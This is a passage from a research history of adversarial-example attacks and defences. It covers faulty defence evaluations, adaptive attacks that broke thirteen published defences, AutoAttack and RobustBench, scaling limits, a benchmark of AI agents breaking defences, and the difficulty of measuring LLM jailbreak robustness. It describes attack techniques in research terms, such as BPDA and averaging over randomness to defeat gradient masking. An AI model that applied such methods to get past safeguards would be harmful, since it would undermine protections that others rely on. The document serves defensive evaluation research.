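One of the zeros in the table came from attacking a faulty copy of the defence, stochastic activation pruning. Dhillon, who had led the work on the defence, and Carlini, who had written the copy for the attack, acknowledged the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020).

The defence averages the network's answers over many random runs, but Carlini's copy left out this step. To restore accuracy on ordinary inputs, he doubled a setting that controls how many units stay on, which weakened the defence. When Dhillon and Carlini corrected the copy, the published attack no longer worked. It produced the chosen wrong class less than 50% of the time, even after 10,000 steps.

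Dhillon and Carlini then noticed that examples made for the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. So they kept the random switching in the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, as in BPDA. This attack cut the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%. The original verdict was right, but the error in the published evidence for it had gone uncorrected for more than two years. Dhillon and Carlini said that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code.

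### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
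- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Increasing the budget does not increase the success rate.

Some of these signs had already appeared in the ICLR papers. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attack with no limit on distortion succeeded less than 5% of the time against the strongest version of Defense-GAN.

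In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a much fuller set of guidelines. The nine contributors included Athalye and creators of well-known defences, such as Mądry and Papernot. They advised anyone who builds a defence to stop defending it at some point and try as hard as possible to break it.

Many of their checks are simple. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the shorter attack had not finished. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally need 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacking one defence took a million. If a defence uses randomness, the tester should fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds. A tester who invents an attack should try it on a defence already known to be broken. Someone proposing a defence that rejects suspicious inputs should also show how many harmless ones it rejects.

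Carlini and colleagues warned against following the checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences did not. They also withdrew support for testing against an attacker who does not know about the defence, as Carlini and Wagner had done with the ten detectors in 2017. Carlini and Wagner had included that test only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak attacker, and they regretted that others cited it to justify using the test themselves.

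### Thirteen more defences

The advice changed what people reported. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea, reported the results for all thirteen, and found a stronger attack on every one.

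These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 32% accuracy |
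| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% accuracy | 37% accuracy |

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to hide the gradient. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the score jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope.

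*The Odds are Odd* detects adversarial examples by adding noise to an input and checking whether the model's class scores, or logits, change in an unusual way. It could catch examples made with PGD, which tend to have unusually high confidence, and those from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which lie close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

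The error-correcting defence combined several networks and passed their outputs through a logarithm and an exponential that should have cancelled out, but rounding errors ruined the gradients. The defence's creators had published a graph showing nearly 40% accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey. They had taken this graph as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

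Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. The defence has a separate detector for each class, and its generative version chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its creators had tested it with an adaptive attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes, even if the correct class's score rose too. If the correct class, "dog", scores 6 and "cat" scores 4, raising both by 5 counts as progress because "cat" reaches 9, but "dog" still wins with 11. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others.

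Some of these defences also weakened adversarial training. ME-Net and the generative version of asymmetrical adversarial training were both less robust than a network with PGD training alone, and k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training had given. With a flawed evaluation, a paper could report an improvement on PGD training, Mądry and colleagues' method, when it had made the method worse.

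No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues noted that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore advised against reusing their attacks as templates or relying on automated tools such as AutoAttack.

### What Carlini expected to find

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he and his co-authors had spent two months on the attacks to find out whether the field had learned from the 2018 case study. He had expected to find that it "undeniably" had. He acknowledged progress, since only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack. But the defences failed in the same way as before. They usually made gradient descent difficult, though some of the papers had argued at length that theirs did not.

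He suggested three causes. Proper evaluation is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Reviewers with the right experience are scarce, so a few broken defences get through by luck. And someone who spends six months building a defence has little reason to break it, because a defence that fails is hard to publish. He did not think people were deliberately running weak tests.

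Carlini also blamed reviewers for preferring sweeping claims. He said that the main conferences rarely accepted papers with modest claims about a restricted attacker, and that papers claiming strong results against every attacker were basically always wrong. He ended without deciding whether defences were improving.

### Whether real attackers follow the rules

Better testing would not help if no real attacker behaved as the tests assumed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed well over fifty defence papers and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who is given a random test image and can change it only within a set limit. Many of the papers cited security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would need to keep their changes imperceptible.

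They went through the usual examples of attacks. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and an intruder facing both a camera and a guard would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses.

An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary images make the attack easier. For Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, PGD training cuts the average number of images needed to find a mistake from about 21 to 8.

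Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with changes beyond the limit it was trained to withstand. Changing only the background pixels, which left the digits easy to read, reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

Goodfellow co-wrote this critique but disagreed with part of it in the same paper. He argued that counting mistakes on ordinary test images does not measure what matters for security, such as whether an attacker can find a mistake easily, repeat it and use it on other models. He also thought designers should estimate how often attacks will occur. For example, one ImageNet defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so it was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial.

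Goodfellow defended small perturbations as a subject for basic research. In a lecture a few weeks earlier, he had called the small-perturbation game the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He said the game was clear and difficult, but not relevant to most practical purposes. So he and his co-authors agreed that it was a poor model of real attacks.

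On this view, the lack of a realistic attacker is a problem for papers that claim to improve security, but not for the research as a whole. A harder objection for Goodfellow is that the best solutions did not carry over to other kinds of attack, although he had hoped in 2014 that they would. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the most successful methods trained directly on the allowed perturbations and seemed to give little protection against others. They suggested presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, and thought this framing might also help explain its popularity with researchers outside security.

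### How broken defences affected the field's growth

Each new defence made a specific claim that attackers could test, and each break left the problem open for another defence. Gilmer and colleagues thought the many papers using norm budgets showed how measurable rules encourage follow-up work. These rules also made it easy to publish results that looked like progress.

Most of the resulting papers proposed defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. About a year later, Carlini estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defences. Researchers had evidently kept working on defences despite two years of well-publicised failures. But Carlini gave no comparable count from before 2018, so we can't tell from his estimate whether the failures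 increased the number of submissions.

Some papers followed directly from the breaks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) re-tested nine defences to see whether those that failed against white-box attackers might still stop weaker ones. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of four more published detectors to 0% in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Earlier attacks had often used too much of the allowed perturbation on fooling either the classifier or the detector. The new attack worked on one at a time, choosing steps that undid little of the progress on the other. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a test for the attacks themselves. The test modifies the defended classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, and an attack that cannot find one is too weak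 to evaluate the defence.

Partial success probably encouraged this work too. At least three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had versions that used adversarial training, so their creators were trying to improve on a method that worked. Other researchers started from unrelated ideas, such as error-correcting codes, and had little to build on.

Showing that published results were wrong took a lot of work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied the nine ICLR defences, only four had complete public code, and the three spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was public or available on request.

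The failures also made researchers more sceptical of new defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that another promising defence had very little robustness, and says that new defences now need strong evidence to convince the community. It also notes that researchers had wrongly dismissed early versions of both PGD training and fast adversarial training.

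## Standard tests, slower gains and a continuing flow of papers, 2020 to 2026

Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors had taken two months to break thirteen defences, and researchers were proposing new ones much faster than that. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run on a new defence without adjusting the test's settings. It let researchers compare defences, and within a few years the comparisons showed that progress was slowing.

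### Four attacks in one test

Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to two features of PGD. One was its fixed step size, which testers can easily choose badly. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. It halves the step and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

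The other feature was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as it did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner had used the gap between two logits instead, but that gap still depends on the overall size of the logits. Croce and Hein divided it by a second gap:

loss = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. A network that multiplied all its logits by 100 would make the same decisions and have the same loss.

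AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

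The four attacks fail on different networks. These are results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255:

| Network | Claimed accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
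| A network with vanishing cross-entropy gradients | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Running only the first attack would have made the third network look almost twice as robust as it was. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, caused most of the drop in k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy, while FAB had no effect on it.

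Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the networks' creators had claimed for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The exception's result differed from the claimed figure by 0.03 points, and its creators had restarted PGD 180 times to get that figure.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because it can overestimate a defence's robustness. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues cut that to 7.4% just by running Square Attack 30 times. An earlier attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence had cut its accuracy to 0.16%.

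### What the leaderboard accepts

A fixed test encourages defences that stop the attacks in it but may fail against others. To address this, Croce and colleagues restricted entries to the RobustBench leaderboard. A network must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop to produce that output. These rules roughly match the three types of obfuscated gradient that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018.

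Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score. AutoAttack warns if Square Attack reduces accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, which is a known sign of a faulty test. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to test each claim, and too few people did so.

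The restrictions excluded some defences that might work, including randomised ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledged this bias but preferred it to a ranking full of inflated scores. They promised to relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

RobustBench also offered more than 80 trained networks for download, so newcomers could study robust models without the expense of training one. Croce and colleagues used them to show, for example, that most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness are underconfident, and that such networks do especially badly on pictures of deer.

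### The record on CIFAR-10

A common test lets us track the best robust accuracy at 8/255 as a single series. The 2020 figures come from Croce and Hein and from the RobustBench website, and the 2021 figure comes from Croce and colleagues' paper. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 records and set the next record itself.

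| Date | Best robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 59.53% | Unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Larger network, with extra images |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Better synthetic images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Modified network design |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | More computation, better allocated |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | A filter added after training |

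Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores 44.04% on the same test. The record therefore rose by about 6.5 points a year until October 2020, and by about 2.6 points a year from then until June 2024.

The top score seems to have stopped rising. When Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 networks on this leaderboard for *VanillaBench*, the record was still 75.28% and none of the networks dated from after 2024. Bunzel does not say why. Perhaps nobody has beaten the record, or perhaps people have stopped submitting entries or maintaining the list.

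The last gain came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter before each activation function in networks that already had adversarial training. If a value lies close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with the average, on the theory that such small variations carry little useful information but an attacker can exploit them. This needed no retraining and barely changed clean accuracy. No gradient passes through the filter near the average, so Amini and colleagues added it only after training. The missing gradient can also impede attacks that rely on gradients, so the 1.57-point gain deserves more suspicion than a gain from training alone, even though AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients.

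Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The record holder for robustness classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

### How far more computation would go

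Bartoldson and colleagues asked why a set of tiny pictures in ten classes was still unsolved after a decade. One possibility was that nobody had used enough computation. To find out, they trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images, since better images made training more effective.

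According to the formulas, the previous record holder appeared too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of its size scored about 1 point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the network that reached 73.71%.

They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and this one assumes that methods stay the same. Two months later, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points with almost no extra computation.

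The 90% ceiling may come more from the test than from the networks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that the record network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

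This undermines an assumption behind the usual budget, that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. The attack can fool a weak network by adding what looks like faint noise, but to fool a robust one it has to change the visible content, which is sometimes possible on images 32 pixels square. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the leaderboard understates how close the best networks are to human performance.

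### Carlini's verdict, and the case against it

Carlini was more pessimistic in his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He presented his own field as a warning to an audience working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He said that after ten years and more than nine thousand papers, researchers had made very limited progress on one small problem. The defence he broke with a one-character change had appeared earlier that year.

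He expected the reply that a field should be judged by its best work, so he showed the best results on CIFAR-10 over time. In 2020 he had been optimistic, because the trend, if extended, would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke, but he said the field had plateaued instead. He thought the problem might have been too hard, since it lets the attacker know everything about the model and change any pixel.

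The CIFAR-10 record rose from about 66% to 74% or 75% over this period, eliminating roughly a quarter of the remaining errors, so "plateaued" is a little strong. Progress also looks slowest on CIFAR-10. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at 4/255 in 2020 kept 27.6% accuracy, and MeanSparse reached 62.1% in 2024. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also rose, from 49% in 2019 to 71% in 2022.

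Testing improved the most. Carlini told the same audience that he could find out in two days whether a new image defence worked. This was a real achievement for a field that had spent years unable to tell good defences from bad ones. Reviewers evidently still accepted bad defences, however.

Researchers kept publishing even as progress slowed. RobustBench's website counted over 2,000 papers in late 2020, less than a quarter of Carlini's figure four years later. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still proposed a new way to make image classifiers robust and described AutoAttack as the standard way to test them. If researchers had come only for the rapid gains of 2017 to 2020, many should have left when the gains shrank. A leaderboard may have helped keep them, because it makes even a one-point improvement visible and publishable.

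### Handing the attacks to AI agents

By 2025, researchers could seldom publish an attack that broke only one defence. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the academic community expects an attack paper to reveal a new kind of failure, usually by breaking eight or more defences at once. This leaves most defences without an independent test. The paper's benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, measures whether AI agents could do this testing.

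Carlini and colleagues began with about 612,000 preprints from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that might describe defences, and the team picked out 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another to include. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' effort, usually because it relied on obsolete software or lacked instructions. The code that did run came from 46 papers and supplied 51 implementations. The team added 24 simplified implementations from a Google self-study course, whose code is short and written to be easy to understand.

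The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images to alter within the usual budget. It succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of its normal level. Carlini and colleagues had it work in four stages, as a human attacker would. It had to run the defended network, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and then extend that to a many-step attack. The table gives the number of real implementations, out of 51, on which each model completed each stage:

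| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real implementations and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones (75%) but only 6 of the real ones, although another passage of the paper gives the latter figure as 9.

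Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. Even the best agent failed to get 20 of the 51 networks running in usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. Agents also failed when a defence obscured its gradients. They followed the useless direction the gradients gave and never corrected it, much as many researchers had done when testing their own defences, which were later broken.

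All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have replaced them. Their scores show how hard the task was then but are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026. Carlini and colleagues expected rapid change, noting that agents had gone from solving 4% to 55% of the problems on a well-known software benchmark in under a year.

### Language models and the loss of a clear target

Many researchers in the field have since moved to large language models, where the best-known problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. Two position papers from 2025 warned that this work would repeat the history of image defences under worse conditions. One has since appeared at ICML 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr.

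Rando and colleagues argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within ε. The test for a jailbreak is whether the answer is harmful, which has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Text also comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't change a word slightly along a gradient, as is possible with a pixel. As a result, people still found stronger attacks by hand than automatic methods did. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be mistaken or fooled. Companies update many of the models studied without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat the experiment.

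Neighbouring problems have changed in the same way. Machine unlearning once meant removing the influence of a particular training example, and a researcher could check the result against a model trained without that example. For a language model, it may mean removing all its information about Harry Potter, which could have come from reviews and encyclopaedia articles as well as the books.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers have lost a useful check on their attacks. An attack on an image model should always succeed when the perturbation has no limit, but automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so researchers can no longer tell whether a failure means a strong model or a weak attack. Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that certificates will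 help, because most certification methods never scaled to large image datasets or needed too much computation, and language models are far bigger.

Both groups want researchers to work on narrower problems that they can measure. Schwinn and colleagues suggest scoring one type of harm at a time, using open models and keeping shared leaderboards. Current benchmarks can, for instance, count copying copyrighted text as a security failure even if the developer never trained the model to avoid it. Rando and colleagues would have researchers state whether each paper aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding, and would require a formal definition only for the second kind. In effect, this defends the small-perturbation problem that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised in 2018, which was artificial but let researchers see clearly which methods did better.

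Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing case. The problems may look harder because researchers have moved from a toy problem to real security. Preventing jailbreaks might be easier in one respect, since a classifier must still label an altered picture of guacamole correctly, whereas a model should never give instructions for a bomb. Newer models also seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

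*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, presented at ICML in 2025, compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computation. On every model in the study, attackers gained more than defenders using adversarial training, though the trends left open the possibility that defenders would eventually gain the advantage with larger adversarially trained models.

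## Which drew researchers in

At least four things could have brought researchers to adversarial examples. The discovery that deep networks misclassify images that have barely been changed may have alarmed or intrigued them. Adversarial training, which from 2017 preserved some of a network's accuracy under attack, may have persuaded them that the problem was solvable. Some may have come for the contest between those building defences and those breaking them, whichever side was ahead. And deep learning was expanding so fast that almost any related topic might have gained thousands of papers.

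The discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks best explains why the first few dozen researchers began studying them, and the popularity of deep learning best explains why so many more followed than had ever worked on spam filters. Adversarial training came too late to attract the first group, though it shaped much of the later research. It is harder to tell how many newcomers it attracted after 2017, because the paper counts are crude and most of the people who have explained their motives entered the field early.

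### Counting the papers

The record of the field's growth combines counts that different people made under different rules, and much of it comes from Carlini. Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers, which by its last update in November 2019 also linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. Updates to the unfiltered list stopped in September 2025. A research group in Japan has since continued it with a program that picks out new preprints every week (Waseda University, *New pages*).

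| Date of count | Papers | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Over 150 in two years | Biggio and Roli, on adversarial examples and countermeasures |
| November 2019 | Over 1,000 in total | Carlini's unfiltered list |
| Late 2020 | Over 2,000 in total | RobustBench's website |
| 2024 | Over 9,000 in total | Carlini's talk |
| September 2025 | 13,697 in total | Carlini's list when it stopped |
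| September 2026 | 2,806 more | Waseda University's continuation |

At face value, the counts show that output rose from about 75 papers a year in 2016 and 2017 to over 400 a year in 2018 and 2019, and averaged about 2,400 a year between late 2020 and September 2025. The continuation then adds 2,806 papers over just under a year, or about 240 a month, including 226 in August 2026. Because a five-year average can hide a peak, output may already have fallen from a higher level.

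The later counts also cover much more than altered images. The Waseda program scores each preprint by how closely its wording resembles that of the papers on Carlini's list, and includes any that score at least 40%. The highest-scoring papers from August 2026 are on familiar subjects such as malware detectors, traffic signs and adversarial training. Many of the lower-scoring papers cover jailbreaks, poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One paper scoring 71% evaluates detectors of AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

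The program learned from Carlini's list, so that list probably had a similar mixture by the end. A total like this can keep rising while interest in the original image problem falls. It shows that a broad field of AI security kept growing, but not that thousands of people a year still work on small perturbations.

Carlini and colleagues trained a separate filter for their benchmark of AI agents and found just over 10,000 preprints from the previous ten years that might concern adversarial examples. Carlini's list was roughly the same size at the time, though he was involved in both counts.

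### Growth in the rest of machine learning

If research output on adversarial examples really rose more than fivefold between 2016–17 and 2018–19, the topic was growing faster than machine learning as a whole. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, only about doubled from 2017 to 2019.

However, the fivefold figure compares two lists compiled under different rules. If Biggio and Roli's count included only half of the papers, the real output would have been about 150 a year in the first period and 350 in the second. That 2.3-fold increase would be little more than general growth. A reliable answer would need yearly counts made under one rule and divided by the total number of machine-learning papers.

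Other topics also grew quickly in those years without any failure to investigate. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow introduced in 2014, produce realistic images by training one network to generate them and another to spot the fakes. Despite the name, they have little to do with adversarial examples. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) found that the number of GAN papers rose every year from 2014 to 2019. A rising number of papers on adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence that an alarming failure or a promising defence drew researchers in.

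Yearly counts exist for one small branch of the literature, on attacks against models that work with tables of data instead of images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 of these papers. The number published each year rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, which the review links to growing interest in generative AI and the large models behind it. That would fit the idea that researchers follow whichever technology is popular, but with only 53 papers, a few active groups could have produced the whole pattern.

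### When the rise began

The best evidence on timing comes from citations. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) hand-sorted the works cited by 16 survey-type papers and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. The surveys cover AI security in general, including leaks of training data and theft of models. Both kinds of paper were rare until about 2015. Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. The apparent fall after 2022 is probably due to the time surveys take to cite new work.

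The rise had therefore begun before Mądry and colleagues published their defence in June 2017. Carlini and Wagner's paper of May 2017 is consistent with this, since it cited fifteen defences and detectors at a time when none had held up. Partly successful defences cannot have caused that first rise, though reports that methods such as distillation worked may have contributed to it.

The demonstration did not impress everyone. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that he and Wagner thought so little of their 2016 paper, which broke distillation, that they first planned to send it to a workshop. They then tried a European security conference, which rejected it. One reviewer said it was not a computer security paper and should go to a machine-learning venue. In the final reviews, reviewers complained that it lacked a clear motivation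 for studying the security of machine learning.

By 2022 the paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference. By then many more people were using and studying neural networks, and a large literature on defences had grown up around the paper. Neural networks had the same weakness in 2016, so the weakness alone cannot explain the change in the paper's reception.

The sharper rise after 2017 fits the idea that adversarial training encouraged newcomers, but even exact yearly totals could not separate its effect from that of other causes. In February 2018, eight months after Mądry and colleagues' paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported breaking most of the defences from one conference. A researcher who entered the field that year could have been responding to the success of adversarial training, to the failure of other defences, or to the popularity of deep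 learning.

Citation counts don't show whether the 2013 discovery, the 2017 defence or the 2018 breaks drew researchers in either. People cite the discovery by habit when they introduce the subject, the defence because they need a baseline, and the breaks for guidance on how to test a defence. Papers often cite all three. Carlini calls citations a "terrible metric of impact". His 2016 paper has more citations than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two basic ways of attacking ciphers, though he considers each of those papers about a hundred times more important than his own.

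### Attack papers and defence papers

If the hope of a solution drew people in, many of them should have worked on defences. Zhang found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper overall, but the ratio varied greatly between conferences:

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
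| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

The three general machine-learning conferences in the table, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, lean slightly towards defence, while security and computer vision conferences lean heavily towards attack. Security researchers may have entered the field to expose a weakness and machine-learning researchers to repair it. But reviewers could also have produced this pattern, if those at security conferences preferred attacks and those at machine-learning conferences preferred new training methods.

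The overall ratio also depends on which surveys Zhang included. One survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and one survey of certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang looked separately at five surveys of adversarial examples. A general one from 2020 cites 45 defence papers and 27 attack papers. The other four cover physical attacks such as stickers and patterned clothing. Two of them cite more attack papers than defence papers, and Zhang gives no defence count for the other two.

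Zhang argues that the widening gap between attack and defence papers counts against the idea that attacks merely came first, as researchers explored a new problem. But in a growing field, the gap would widen even if the ratio stayed the same. If a field grows from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap becomes ten times as large, even though researchers divide their effort between attacks and defences as before.

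Carlini and colleagues' filter gives a lower share for defences. Of the roughly 10,000 preprints that might concern adversarial examples, it marked 1,652 as possible defences, or about one in six. They set it to accept many false positives so that it would miss few real defences. Besides attacks, the remaining papers include surveys, theory and work on neighbouring subjects. Zhang left such papers out before calculating the ratio, which is one reason defences make up 45% of that sample.

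Researchers' publications are also an imperfect guide to what attracted them to the field. As Zhang points out, an attack needs to succeed only once, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Someone who entered the field hoping to build a defence might fail and publish an attack instead.

### How many people joined the contest

Far fewer researchers appear to break other people's defences than to propose new ones. Most attack papers instead find new ways to fool ordinary models, or new kinds of model to fool. Carlini and colleagues reported that later work had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, compared with more than a thousand papers that may have proposed one.

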